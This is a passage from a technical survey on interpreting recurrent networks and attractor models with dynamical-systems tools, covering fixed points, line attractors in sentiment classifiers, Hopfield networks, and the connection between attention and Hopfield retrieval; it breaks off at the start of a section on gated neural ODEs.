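where $J_{\text{rec}}$ is the usual Jacobian and $J_{\text{inp}}$ contains the derivatives of the update with respect to the input. The eigenvalues of $J_{\text{rec}}$ show how long the network remembers. A displacement along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks to about 37% of its size after $1/|\ln|\lambda||$ steps, provided $|\lambda|$ is below 1. That is less than two steps for an eigenvalue of 0.5, about 100 for 0.99 and about 1,000 for 0.999.

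What remains is to connect these memories to the inputs and outputs. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ has a right eigenvector $r_a$, the direction in which the state moves, and a left eigenvector $\ell_a$, which measures how much of any push goes into that direction. If the network takes in an input $u$ and then runs for $k$ more steps, the input's contribution to the state is

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \left(\ell_a^{\top} J_{\text{inp}}\, u\right).$$

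The term in brackets is the amount of the input that enters memory $a$, the power of $\lambda_a$ is the fraction that remains after that many steps, and $r_a$ is the direction in which it changes the network's state. The output depends on this memory only if the output weights have a nonzero dot product with $r_a$. A network with 100 units has 100 such terms, but after a few dozen steps only those with eigenvalues close to 1 still contribute much.

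### What the linear approximation can be trusted for

The usual theoretical support for this procedure is the Hartman-Grobman theorem. According to the theorem, a nonlinear system near a hyperbolic fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation. In a discrete-time system, a fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of its Jacobian has magnitude 1.

The theorem applies in some neighbourhood of the fixed point but does not give its size, and strong inputs may keep a network outside it. The equivalence is also only qualitative. A point where errors halve at every step counts as equivalent to one where they shrink by 10%, although the second keeps information for much longer. Reading memory times from eigenvalues therefore also requires the state to stay close enough to the point for the linear formula to be numerically accurate.

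The theorem also excludes the points that matter most for storing graded quantities. Points on a line attractor aren't hyperbolic, because they have an eigenvalue of 1 along the line. The linear approximation can be wrong at non-hyperbolic points. If the one-unit memory's feedback connection has a strength of exactly 1, the approximation at 0 predicts that a small nudge will last forever, but the unit slowly returns to 0. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the theory and report that it has not caused major problems in practice. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly empirical.

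### Eight memories at the corners of a cube

The classic test case is the 3-bit flip-flop task, which tests a three-bit memory. A network has three input channels, each with a corresponding output. At each step, a channel carries −1, 0 or +1, and its output has to show the last nonzero value on that channel. The network must be able to hold any of the eight possible combinations of outputs.

We can build a solution by hand from three separate copies of the one-unit memory. Each copy has fixed points at 0 and ±0.96, so the system has $3^3 = 27$ fixed points, arranged in a cube. The eight corners are stable and store the eight combinations. At the midpoint of each of the 12 edges, one unit is at 0 and the other two are at ±0.96. The growth rates there are +1, −0.83 and −0.83, so the midpoint is a saddle point, which trajectories approach from two directions and leave along the third. The six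 face centres have two unstable directions, and the centre of the cube has three.

To flip one bit, an input has to push the state from one corner past the saddle at the midpoint of an edge. The state then settles at the next corner without further input. The saddle's attracting directions form the boundary between the two corners' basins of attraction, and its repelling direction leads to the corners themselves.

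Smith and colleagues found much the same arrangement in a network of 100 gated recurrent units (GRUs) that was trained rather than designed by hand. GRUs have extra learned terms that control how much of the old state each update keeps. The researchers searched the trained network for fixed points and plotted each one by the three outputs it would produce. Stable points lay at the corners of a cube, with saddles between them. Their version of the task requires an output to change in the same step as the pulse, so the state may jump over a boundary instead of moving gradually past a saddle. The boundary still determines where the state settles.

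The result reduces 100 interacting units to a few points and the routes between them. Finding out which corner stores which combination still required the output weights, and people already knew a good solution to this task. A harder test is whether fixed points can reveal how a network handles real data.

### A line that keeps the score

Maheswaranathan and Williams tried the method on networks that read a review word by word and then judge whether it is positive or negative. They trained a plain recurrent network and three gated ones: a GRU, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network and an update-gate network. The data came from 50,000 IMDB film reviews, 500,000 Yelp reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews.

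Their main example is an LSTM network trained on Yelp reviews. The activity of its individual units looks hard to interpret, but two or three directions in the state space account for about 90% of the variation across 1,000 test reviews. Before training, the states spread over many more directions. The search found about 500 fixed points, which lie along a single curve that runs in the same direction as the output weights. The network behaves like a line attractor, and when the input stopped, it nearly came to rest within a few steps from every starting state the researchers tried.

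The eigenvalues show how long a position on the line lasts. The slowest-decaying memory has a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two have time constants of about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, the slowest memory retains about 84% of the first word's contribution, and a memory with a time constant of 100 words retains about 17%.

The left eigenvector of the slowest memory shows that words such as "amazing" push the state one way, words such as "horrible" push it the other way, and neutral words hardly move it. The right eigenvector points along the line, so these pushes add up along it. The researchers conclude that in nearly all cases the network's key activity is simply counting positive and negative words.

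This also shows what position on the line represents, because the researchers linked it to both the input words and the network's verdict. However, they needed a separate classifier to label the words as positive, negative or neutral.

The linear approximation at the nearest fixed point predicted the network's next state with a typical error of about 10% of the length of the whole state vector. This is less impressive than it looks if the state usually moves by only a small fraction of its length in one step. Over many steps, the errors accumulated and the approximation's path diverged from the network's. The linearised network was also a much less accurate classifier than the original. Because a linear model trained directly did only about 3% worse than the LSTM, the paper attributes the loss of accuracy to the accumulated errors and not to a lack of expressive power in linear models. The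 linear account thus identifies the mechanism but is not a usable replacement for the network.

The choice of task also made a simple explanation more likely. A bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a weight and ignores word order, is about as accurate as the recurrent networks:

| Test accuracy | Bag of words | Plain network | Update-gate network | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
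| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

On IMDB, the simple classifier beat all four networks. Counting words solves nearly all of the task, so it isn't very surprising that a network works that way. But the gated networks' lead of about two percentage points on Yelp must come from something that the word count leaves out. The line attractor appeared across architectures and datasets, except in a plain network on Yelp that oscillated, although whether separately trained networks share a solution is a larger question.

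### The words that push the state off the line

"Not bad" is praise, but a network that only counts words would treat it as criticism. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* looks for the mechanism that lets trained networks handle such phrases. Shuffling the words of each Yelp review lowered the accuracy of the gated networks by about four percentage points, to roughly that of a bag-of-words classifier, so their advantage over that classifier came from using word order.

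They first studied the problem in an invented language. Its ordinary words have values from −2 to 2, one special word doubles the value of the next word, and another reverses the sign of the next four. A GRU network trained on this language again had a line attractor, and ordinary words moved the state along the line. The special words moved the state off the line, into regions where the network responds differently to the words that follow. The state stayed off the line for one step after the doubling word and four after the reversing word, which matches the number of words each one affects.

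Nobody could list such words in advance for English, so the researchers measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words in the Yelp data changed $J_{\text{inp}}$, the network's response to the next word. Most had little effect. The words with a large effect included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as expected, but also "two" and "poisoning", which are harder to explain. After "not" or "extremely", the state returned to the line over 5 to 10 steps. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in where these words moved the state, and the average time constants along them were 2.6 and 4.3 words.

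To test whether these directions matter, the researchers deleted the part of the state that lay in the modifier subspace (the few directions they had identified) at every step. The network still counted positive and negative words but no longer responded properly to "not" and "extremely" in the example sentences. Its accuracy on the test reviews fell about as much as when they shuffled the words. Deleting the same number of random directions made almost no difference. This is better evidence than a plot of the state space because it shows that the network needs the identified directions and that they have the specific role the explanation gives them.

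Analysis of the same directions also showed, unexpectedly, that the network gives extra weight to the first words of a review. This happens because its starting state lies far from the line, where it has much the same effect as the word "extremely". Removing this displacement from the starting state lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews, while removing random directions did not lower it.

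As a further check, the researchers built the mechanism into the bag-of-words classifier. They added three sets of word weights that become active after a modifier and then fade, along with similar adjustments for the beginning and end of a review. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU network's 95.84%. The improved classifier is easy to describe, but with a vocabulary of 90,000 words it has more than half a million weights. It is readable because nearly every weight belongs to a particular word.

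These are early results on small networks. Each network makes a single binary classification, and the plain recurrent network never learned to handle "not" properly, so it had no modifier mechanism to find. Still, the two studies together give a fairly complete explanation of a network trained on real text.

### Fixed points of a network that is never at rest

The most serious objection to this approach is that $q$ usually describes a network without input, while a working network receives an input at every step. An input can move fixed points or destroy them, as it does in the one-unit memory. A map of the fixed points at zero input may therefore be of little use for predicting where the state goes under a changing input.

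In the sentiment networks, zero was a reasonable choice of input. Maheswaranathan and Williams found that the average word vector was very close to zero, and using that average instead did not change their results. But the choice can hide mechanisms like the one for modifiers, which depends on states that the network visits only just after certain words. The first two principal components, where the line attractor was clear, did not contain those states.

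If an input stays constant for a whole trial, the search for fixed points can keep it at its actual value. Smith and colleagues did this for a 128-unit network that receives two streams of random numbers and a cue specifying which stream to add up and which to ignore. They found a different line attractor for each cue, and the two never exist together. For each cue, the left eigenvector overlaps strongly with the relevant stream and is nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant one, so the irrelevant numbers enter the network but barely affect the memory. Setting the cue to zero would have described a situation that never occurs in the task.

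Words don't stay constant, and with more categories the map at zero input becomes harder to relate to the task. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained small networks to recognise what a user wants from a voice assistant, such as a weather forecast or some music. Their first dataset, SNIPS, has seven intents of roughly equal frequency. One might expect seven attractors. Searching from more than 25,000 states, they found fewer:

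| Network | Units | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Plain | 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The states at the ends of sentences nevertheless form seven clear clusters, one for each intent, and each cluster lies in nearly the same direction as the output weights for its intent. The clusters probably don't need attractors because the network classifies each sentence as soon as it ends. The words can move the state to the right region, and it doesn't matter whether the state would stay there. A list of this network's attractors would therefore be a poor guide to the categories it distinguishes.

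The trajectories and clusters were more informative. On ATIS, a set of airline enquiries in which almost 74% of the examples have the same intent, a GRU network with 64 units reached 93.7% accuracy over 16 intents. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found large, well-separated clusters for the common intents, while most of the rare ones merged into a single dense region. The intent "meal", with six training examples, had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of zero. The clusters in the state space help to explain this failure, which can't be seen from the overall accuracy.

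*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case against relying on fixed points. A hidden Markov model jumps at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing various symbols. The researchers trained plain recurrent networks to reproduce the output statistics of several such models, using only random numbers as input. The simplest model has two hidden states and switches between them with a probability of 5% per step. One would expect the network trained on it to have two attractors, with noise occasionally pushing it from one to the other.

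Without input, however, each of the networks that Torre and colleagues analysed in detail, all with 150 units, settled at a single fixed point. From that fixed point alone, one would conclude that the network keeps no memory of its past. With its normal random input, the network's state instead moves around a closed loop in one direction, slowly through regions that correspond to different outputs and quickly between them. Torre and colleagues say that the standard linearisation around fixed points gives "limited insight" here.

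They understood the network by other means, running short simulations from many points in the state space with different random inputs and recording how long the output took to change. In the slow regions, this noise strongly affects what happens next. Just beyond them are zones with a few unstable directions, and a state that gets through one continues to the next slow region almost regardless of the noise.

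They then traced these crossings to individual units in the two-state network. Two larger populations, of about 70 units, accumulate the random input, and two groups of three "kick neurons" start the crossings, one group for each direction. Silencing a group of kick neurons, or cutting off the random input to the population that drives it, trapped the state in its slow region. Doubling the activity of the kick neurons made the state overshoot its destination. Interfering with the random input to other neurons did not affect the switching.

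This explanation of a trained network succeeds, and much of it concerns trajectories and Jacobians. But the single fixed point provided only a small part of it. The researchers also had to study the network under its normal input and combine the dynamics with a diagram of its connections.

### Linear models that follow the state

The standard method produces a list of fixed points but no rule for choosing among them when the network's state lies between them, and its predictions drift away from the network's actual behavior over many steps. Smith and colleagues partly solve these problems by training the network together with a second system that switches between linear approximations as it runs.

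The second system has its own state $a_t$. At each step, a small auxiliary network $E$ selects a point $e_t = E(a_t)$, and the state then changes according to the main network's linear approximation at that point:

$$a_{t+1} = e_t + J_{\text{rec}}(e_t)\,(a_t - e_t) + J_{\text{inp}}(e_t)\,(u_t - u^*),$$

where $u^*$ is a reference input, usually zero or the value of a constant cue. The training objective rewards both systems for solving the task. It also penalises $e_t$ for not being a fixed point of the main network, and $a_t$ for differing from the main network's state. The result is a recurrent network with a linear description for every state it visits.

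On the three-bit memory and the two-stream task, this description followed the network through whole trials with much less error than the standard method, even though the standard method received the network's true state before each one-step prediction. The researchers also put their model inside a sequential autoencoder, which compresses a recording into a starting state and regenerates the recording by running learned dynamics from that state. The recording covered 202 neurons of a monkey during 2,296 reaching movements. The model could have switched linear systems at every step, but it used effectively the same one throughout all the trials, so one set of eigenvalues describes its dynamics for all the reaches.

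The extra training can change the network it is meant to explain. In the three-bit task, it replaced the usual stable corners and saddles with eight points that are only marginally stable, each with two or three eigenvalues very close to 1. This happened even when the extra training started from an ordinary network that had already learned the task. The new network uses a different mechanism. At each of the eight points, its most persistent memories respond to the three pulses that would change a stored bit but not to the three that would repeat one. An accurate account of the new network therefore doesn't explain how the original one worked. On the two-stream task and the monkey data, the extra training did not change the fixed points dramatically.

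Switching also doesn't fully remove the problem of changing inputs. The second system accepts a new input at every step, but once $e_t$ is chosen, the input's effect is linear, and $e_t$ has to be close to a fixed or slow point at the reference input. After "not", a sentiment network is away from its line attractor, so a switching model would need a suitable slow point that reproduces the network's response to words from there. Networks that imitate hidden Markov models look even harder to approximate, because a network with a single fixed point may give the model little to switch between. Smith and colleagues expect their approximation to break down only when linear approximations around fixed points cannot describe the dynamics well, and they suggest using the model to look for such cases.

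## Do attractor networks show their computation by design?

To explain a trained recurrent network, researchers have to find its fixed points and then work out what each one does. The designer of an attractor network first decides where the fixed points should be, then chooses weights that put them there. So if any neural networks are understandable by construction, attractor networks should be.

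### An energy that never rises

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described the best-known attractor network. Hopfield wanted a content-addressable memory, which returns a whole stored item when given part of it. In his example, the memory should retrieve a full physics reference from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)".

Hopfield's units had the values 0 and 1. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) gives the version with values −1 and +1, which makes the arithmetic easier. A pattern $\xi$ assigns one of these values to every unit. To store $n$ patterns, the designer sets the weight between units $i$ and $j$ to

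$$w_{ij} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{n} \xi_i^{\mu}\,\xi_j^{\mu}, \qquad w_{ii} = 0.$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ between two units is the number of patterns in which they agree minus the number in which they disagree. The network updates one randomly chosen unit at a time. Unit $i$ adds up its weighted inputs, $h_i = \sum_j w_{ij}s_j$, and takes the sign of the result, or keeps its old value if the sum is zero.

Hopfield proved that these updates never raise the quantity

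$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\,s_i s_j,$$

the network's energy. Suppose unit $i$ changes from $s_i$ to $s_i'$. Only the terms that contain this unit change, and each pair of units occurs twice in the sum, once with $w_{ij}$ and once with $w_{ji}$. The two weights are equal, so the doubling cancels the factor of one half and

$$\Delta E = -(s_i' - s_i)\,h_i.$$

If the unit flips, $s_i' - s_i$ has the same sign as $h_i$, and the energy falls by $2|h_i|$. Since every flip lowers the energy and there are only $2^N$ states, the flips must eventually stop at a fixed point. The one-unit memory had a similar guarantee, but this one covers networks of any size.

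The proof needs both symmetric weights and one-at-a-time updates. If two units with a connection of +1 start at (1, −1) and update at the same time, each copies the other and they swap values forever. If unit 1 copies unit 2 but unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1, the weights are asymmetric, and the units cycle through four states forever even when they update alternately. Hopfield simulated 30-unit networks with random asymmetric weights and found that 50 runs of one network typically ended in one of two or three places. Most of these were stable states, but he also saw short cycles and chaotic wandering within a small region. A network without symmetric weights may therefore still settle, but the energy argument no longer guarantees it.

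### One pattern in four units

Suppose a four-unit network stores only (1, 1, −1, −1). The weight is +1 between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, and −1 between all other pairs. If we flip the second unit, the network starts at (1, −1, −1, −1):

| Unit | Value | Summed input | Value after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

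Only unit 2 changes, regardless of which unit the network updates first. The energy falls from 0 to −6, and the network recovers the pattern.

The network has 16 possible states, so we can list where each of them ends. The pattern and its four neighbours, which differ from it in one unit, end at the pattern. Another five end at (−1, −1, 1, 1), the pattern with every sign reversed. This reverse was not stored, but the weights depend only on whether units agree, so they are the same for a pattern and its reverse. The other six states match the pattern in exactly two units. In these states, every unit's input opposes its current value, so the first unit to update flips, and that flip determines where the network ends. Because the update order is random, these states have no single basin.

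Anyone who knows a pattern the designer stored can confirm that it is a fixed point by computing one sum per unit, and the energy argument shows that the network will stop at some state. Neither the check nor the argument shows what (1, 1, −1, −1) stands for. Knowing the stored patterns also isn't enough to predict what else the network will recall, and this problem gets worse as more patterns are stored.

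### Fixed points that nobody stored

A large network of $N$ units that stores three random patterns also has a stable state that is not one of them. In this state, each unit takes the value it has in at least two of the patterns. The state agrees with each pattern in about three quarters of the units, so agreements outnumber disagreements by about $N/2$. Each pattern therefore adds about $N/2$ times its own value for a unit to that unit's input. The total has the sign of the majority value, so no unit changes.

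Hopfield found such states in his simulations. He stored five random patterns in 30 units, which made ten intended fixed points counting each pattern's reversal, and started the network from random states. About 85% of the runs ended at an intended point and 5% very near one, but 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". Some intended points had much larger basins than others and attracted about 20 times as many runs. When he started the network with at most five units flipped from a stored pattern, it reached the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time, but with 12 flipped it did so only about 20% of the time.

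The network can store only a limited number of patterns because they interfere with one another. When a network of $N$ units is in one of its $n$ stored patterns, that pattern adds $N-1$ to each unit's input in the right direction. The other patterns add a random amount with a typical size of $\sqrt{(n-1)(N-1)}$. With 100 units and 5 patterns, these amounts are 99 and about 20, and errors are very rare. With 15 patterns, the random amount grows to about 37. About 0.4% of the units then receive an input with the wrong sign, and each unit that flips weakens the input that keeps the others correct. In Hopfield's simulations of 100 units, the network almost always recalled 5 patterns exactly, but with 15 patterns about half of them changed into something quite different.

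*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) summarises later results on this limit. For random patterns, it is about $0.138N$ if small errors are acceptable and below $N/(4\log N)$ if every pattern must be exactly stable. For 100 units, that is about 14 and 5 patterns. The total number of stable states, however, grows exponentially with $N$, so the designer of a large network has chosen only a small fraction of them. Exploring the rest can be computationally hard even for someone who knows every weight.

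The stored patterns are also much easier for the designer to identify than for someone who sees only the weights. If the network stores one pattern, a single row of the weight matrix reveals it, up to a reversal of signs. But when it stores ten, each weight is a sum of contributions from all ten, and recovering the patterns takes a search.

### Lines and rings that almost stand still

A Hopfield network stores separate items. To model the memory of a continuous quantity, such as the direction an animal's head is pointing, neuroscientists use continuous attractors, which include lines, rings and surfaces of fixed points.

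Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two units that inhibit each other:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + \max(0,\, 1 - x_2), \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 + \max(0,\, 1 - x_1).$$

Every state with $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and no negative activity is a fixed point, with eigenvalues −2 and 0. The sum of the two activities quickly returns to 1 after a disturbance, while their difference $d = x_1 - x_2$ keeps whatever value it has, so it can serve as a memory.

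Now let the inhibition have strength $1 + \varepsilon$ instead of 1. As long as both units are active, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\frac{dd}{dt} = \varepsilon d.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, any difference grows until one unit silences the other, which leaves two stable states with a saddle between them. If $\varepsilon$ is −0.01, the difference shrinks to zero and only one stable state remains. The line of fixed points exists only if $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero, and no brain or training procedure can set a connection that precisely. Neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem.

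Rings are just as fragile. When Ságodi and colleagues made small random changes to the weights of a six-neuron model of the fruit fly's sense of direction, the model's continuous ring collapsed to between 2 and 12 separate fixed points. Another standard design with $N$ neurons has $N$ stable points spaced around a ring, and the ring becomes exact only in the limit of infinitely many neurons.

Ságodi and colleagues reply that what is left of a continuous attractor after such a change can still store a memory. In the two-unit example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the difference changes by only about 10% in ten units of time, whereas the sum recovers from a disturbance in about two. The state still moves quickly to something like the old line and then drifts slowly along it. Using a theorem by Fenichel, they show that if the original attractor is bounded and pulls in nearby states at a definite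 rate, a small enough change to the rule leaves a nearby attracting set of the same shape, on which the state moves slowly. They also prove that the average memory error after a time $t$ is at most $t$ times the highest drift speed on this set. In the two-unit example, this bound allows an average error in the difference of about 0.1 after ten units of time, and the actual average is about half that.

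To see whether training finds such solutions, they trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs with 64 to 256 units to remember an angle or track a changing one. The networks they analysed all had a slow set with the right shape, usually a ring of alternating stable points and saddles. During the 256 steps of a training trial, the drift speed limited the error, as the theory predicts. After that, the number of fixed points mattered more, because the remembered angle drifts to the nearest stable fixed point. Networks that performed equally well during the trial could therefore differ greatly in what they remembered much later.

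Networks with different types of phase portrait can therefore perform the same computation. For example, a ring with 4 fixed points and a ring with 12 are the same kind of angle memory over a short enough delay. The explanation that covers both is approximate and must specify a time scale. It may not cover every network that can remember an angle, because Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the state during training, which favours attracting solutions, and used a linear readout, which excludes some others. They also say that their theory doesn't rule out good solutions far from any continuous attractor.

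### Classes as planted fixed points

Designers can also build attractors into a network that learns. In the EODECA classifier, each unit on its own settles at $+a$ or $-a$, and each class has a pattern of these two values. Marino and colleagues choose the connection matrix so that it maps every class pattern to zero. The connections then exert no force at these patterns, so the patterns are fixed points. They are stable if every eigenvalue of the connection matrix is below $8a^2\gamma/\beta$, which is easy to check. Here $\gamma$ is the strength of each unit's pull toward $\pm a$, and $\beta$ scales the connections. EODECA correctly classified 98.06% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set, against 98.23% for a standard network. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, it reached 88.21% against 89.36%.

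Pacifico and colleagues worry that such a restricted form may be unable to produce the vector field that a harder task needs. Their own classifier is a neural ODE with the more flexible rule

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + A_1 f(A_2 x + b_2) + b_1,$$

where $f$ is the nonlinear function of a layer of hidden units. A chosen point $\bar{x}$ is a fixed point if $A_1 s = \bar{x} - b_1$, where $s = f(A_2\bar{x} + b_2)$ is the hidden activity at that point. With the other parameters given, this is a linear equation for $A_1$. If there are more hidden units than classes, the equations for all the classes normally have infinitely many solutions in common, and training can move freely among them without ever losing a planted point.

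The stability of a planted point depends on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there, $-I + A_1 D A_2$, where $D$ contains the slopes of the hidden units. This Jacobian changes as $A_1$ changes. Training reduces the distance between the state at a preset time $T$ and the planted point of the correct class, but the objective has no term for the eigenvalues. To classify a new input, the system runs until $T$ and returns the class of the nearest planted point.

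The first test was to separate two interleaved spirals in a plane, with planted points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The classifier got 92.2% of the test points right. After training, the eigenvalues were −0.67 and −11.11 at one planted point and −1.02 and −11.06 at the other, so both were attractors. But both had been stable before training too, with eigenvalues of −0.51 and −1.16, so this experiment doesn't show that training creates stability.

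The evidence for that comes from experiments on images. For Fashion-MNIST, Pacifico and colleagues deliberately started one network with all 7,840 eigenvalues at its ten planted points unstable. After training, all of them had negative real parts, so the points were stable. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, about 1% of the eigenvalues were unstable with ordinary starting weights, and none were unstable after training in any of five runs. They attribute this to unstable points repelling the trajectories that training tries to bring close to them. Training does not guarantee stability, however, and when they planted the points very far from the data, some of the trained networks had unstable planted points. A trajectory could pass close enough to such a point to count as correct at time $T$ and then move away.

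Even with stable points, the answer often comes well before the state settles. The spiral classifier runs for 1.2 units of time, and at an eigenvalue of −0.67, a displacement still has about 45% of its original size by then. About 8% of the test points switched between the right and wrong class at least twice on the way, and this rose to about 40% for more tightly wound spirals.

In one experiment, a model classified most points correctly without using one of its planted attractors. The task was to separate a disc from a ring-shaped region around it, with both planted attractors outside the data. Trajectories in a plane can't cross, so points from the disc could not get out through the ring. Training produced an extra, unplanted attractor inside the disc. In six runs, no test point from the disc came close to its intended attractor, yet accuracy averaged 93.4% because the extra attractor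 was nearer to the correct planted attractor than to the other. Someone who saw only the design and the accuracy would have wrongly explained how the model classified the disc. With a third dimension, the disc's trajectories could pass beneath the ring, 94% of them ended near the intended attractor, and accuracy rose to 99.5%.

Pacifico and colleagues do not claim better accuracy than a standard network with the same number of parameters, and they say that theirs costs more to run:

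| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 784 raw pixels | 320 numbers from an encoder |
| Accuracy, planted classifier | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Accuracy, standard network | 89.5% | 84.7% |
| Operations per image, planted classifier | 251 million | 376 million |
| Operations per image, standard network | 3.1 million | 311 million |

The extra computation on Fashion-MNIST comes from repeating the same rule for 80 steps. Stopping after 43 steps nearly halved it with almost no loss of accuracy.

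The two image results mean different things for interpretability because only the Fashion-MNIST model classifies with the dynamics alone, starting from the pixels. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional encoder first turns each photograph into 320 numbers, which become the starting state. The encoder contains about 91% of the model's 3.74 million parameters and is trained together with the dynamics. An ordinary classifier attached to the same type of encoder did equally well, so much of the recognition probably happens before the dynamics begin. Applying the nearest-point rule directly to the encoder's output would test this. On the spirals, that rule does no better than chance at time zero. Whatever the result on CIFAR-10, the planted points can explain only the last stage of the model, and the encoder is an ordinary deep network.

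### One step of a Hopfield network inside a transformer

Later work raised the storage limit by changing the energy function. The classic energy depends on the squares of the similarities between the state and the stored patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues recount that replacing the square with a higher power $k$ makes the capacity proportional to $N^{k-1}$, and that an exponential function raises it to $2^{N/2}$. In the exponential case, every stored pattern is a fixed point, but its basin shrinks to nothing, so the network can't recover the pattern from a damaged copy.

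Ramsauer and colleagues then let the states be continuous and derived the update

$$x^{\text{new}} = X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}x),$$

where the columns of $X$ are the stored patterns. The update measures the similarity of the state to each pattern, and the softmax function turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1. The new state is the weighted average of the patterns. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the weight on the best match. Repeating the update never raises the energy, and a single update is usually enough to retrieve a pattern that is very different from the others.

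This calculation is also central to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. For each token (a word or word fragment), an attention layer compares a query with the keys of other tokens and returns an average of their values, weighted by softmax. The query corresponds to the state and the keys to the stored patterns, with $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$ for keys of $d$ numbers. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) gives the conditions for an exact match: a single attention head and projection matrices that leave their inputs unchanged. A real transformer has many heads, and learned projections produce its queries, keys and values. The Hopfield update describes the calculation between these projections.

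Attention performs only one update, which also matters. Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1), and we start from the damaged copy (1, −1, −1, −1) as before. With $\beta = 1$, one update gives about (0.96, 1, −1, −0.96), which is nearly the first pattern. If $m$ is the difference between the two softmax weights, each further update replaces $m$ with $\tanh(2m)$. The fixed points are therefore 0 and ±0.96, the same as in the one-unit memory, and the network distinguishes the two patterns.

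For keys of four numbers, though, attention uses $\beta = 1/2$. One update then gives about (0.76, 1, −1, −0.76), which still looks like successful retrieval. But each further update would change $m$ to $\tanh(m)$, whose only fixed point is 0, so the state would slowly approach (0, 1, −1, 0), the average of both patterns. The attractor would therefore be a misleading guide to this layer's output. In a trained transformer, the projections can lengthen the keys and queries, which has the same effect as raising $\beta$, so training determines which case applies.

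Ramsauer and colleagues used the correspondence to classify the attention heads of BERT, a language model from 2018. They counted how many tokens it took to make up 90% of a head's attention. Heads that averaged over more than half of the tokens were common in the lower layers, while most heads in the last layers averaged over between 1/32 and 1/8 of them. In Hopfield terms, the first group corresponds to fixed points that blend many patterns, and the second to fixed points that blend a few. This description is useful, but the count comes directly from the attention weights and requires no knowledge of attractors.

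The overlap between dynamical systems and neural networks thus extends to attention, which makes attractor networks and deep networks hard to contrast sharply. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) treats attention as a limiting case of a broader family of Hopfield networks and derives a new attention layer from the general case. But the convergence proof doesn't extend to a whole transformer, because it assumes that the patterns stay the same between updates. The designer of a Hopfield memory chooses the patterns once, whereas a transformer uses learned projections to compute new ones from every text and in every layer. An analyst who knows that a head performs one Hopfield update still has to find out what its keys and queries encode.

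## Is a neural ODE easier to understand than a deep network?

A neural ODE with a fixed vector field has a single phase portrait for its whole computation, whereas an analyst has to study each layer of a transformer afresh. But the vector field is usually a feed-forward network with hidden layers, and evaluating it repeatedly with a solver doesn't make its weights any clearer. The motion can become easier to analyse, mainly when the state has only two or three numbers. How useful this is depends on whether models with so few state variables can do anything worth explaining.

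### A memory small enough to draw

Kim and colleagues tested this with a gated neural ODE,

$$\tau\frac{dx}{dt} = G(x,u) \odot \left[-x + F(x,u)\right],$$

where $F$ and $G$ are feed-forward networks, $\tau$ sets the overall time scale and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each entry of $G$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that scales the speed of one state variable. With one variable, no input, $\tau = 1$, an open gate and $F(x) = \tanh(2x)$, this is the one-unit memory. If $F$ has no hidden layers and the gates stay open, it is a plain recurrent network in continuous time.

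The gates help a model hold a graded value. Without a gate, a one-unit memory that starts at 0.5 soon settles at 0.96, and the original number is lost. If a gate slows the unit by a factor of 100, the state reaches only about 0.53 in ten units of time. A gate that nearly closes between inputs and opens when an input arrives can turn almost any state into a temporary memory.

The task was a harder version of the three-bit memory. All the types of network that Kim and colleagues tried could solve the original version, using eight stable fixed points. In the variable-amplitude version, a pulse can have any value between −1 and 1, and each output has to hold the value of the latest pulse on its channel, so eight fixed points are no longer enough. The researchers trained each type of network with 27 combinations of settings and compared the best runs. With six state variables, the gated neural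 ODE reached a mean squared error below 0.01, while the ungated neural ODE and three kinds of recurrent network stayed at 0.025 or above. A model that always answered zero would have an error of about 0.33, so the other networks had also learned much of the task.

With 100 state variables, a GRU network also got below 0.01. The task requires remembering only three numbers, but it took more than ten directions to account for 90% of the variation in the 100-unit networks' states, so training did not by itself confine their activity to about three directions. The gated neural ODE was the only network that still got below 0.01 with just three state variables.

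To draw the whole vector field, Kim and colleagues reduced the task to two channels and the model to two state variables:

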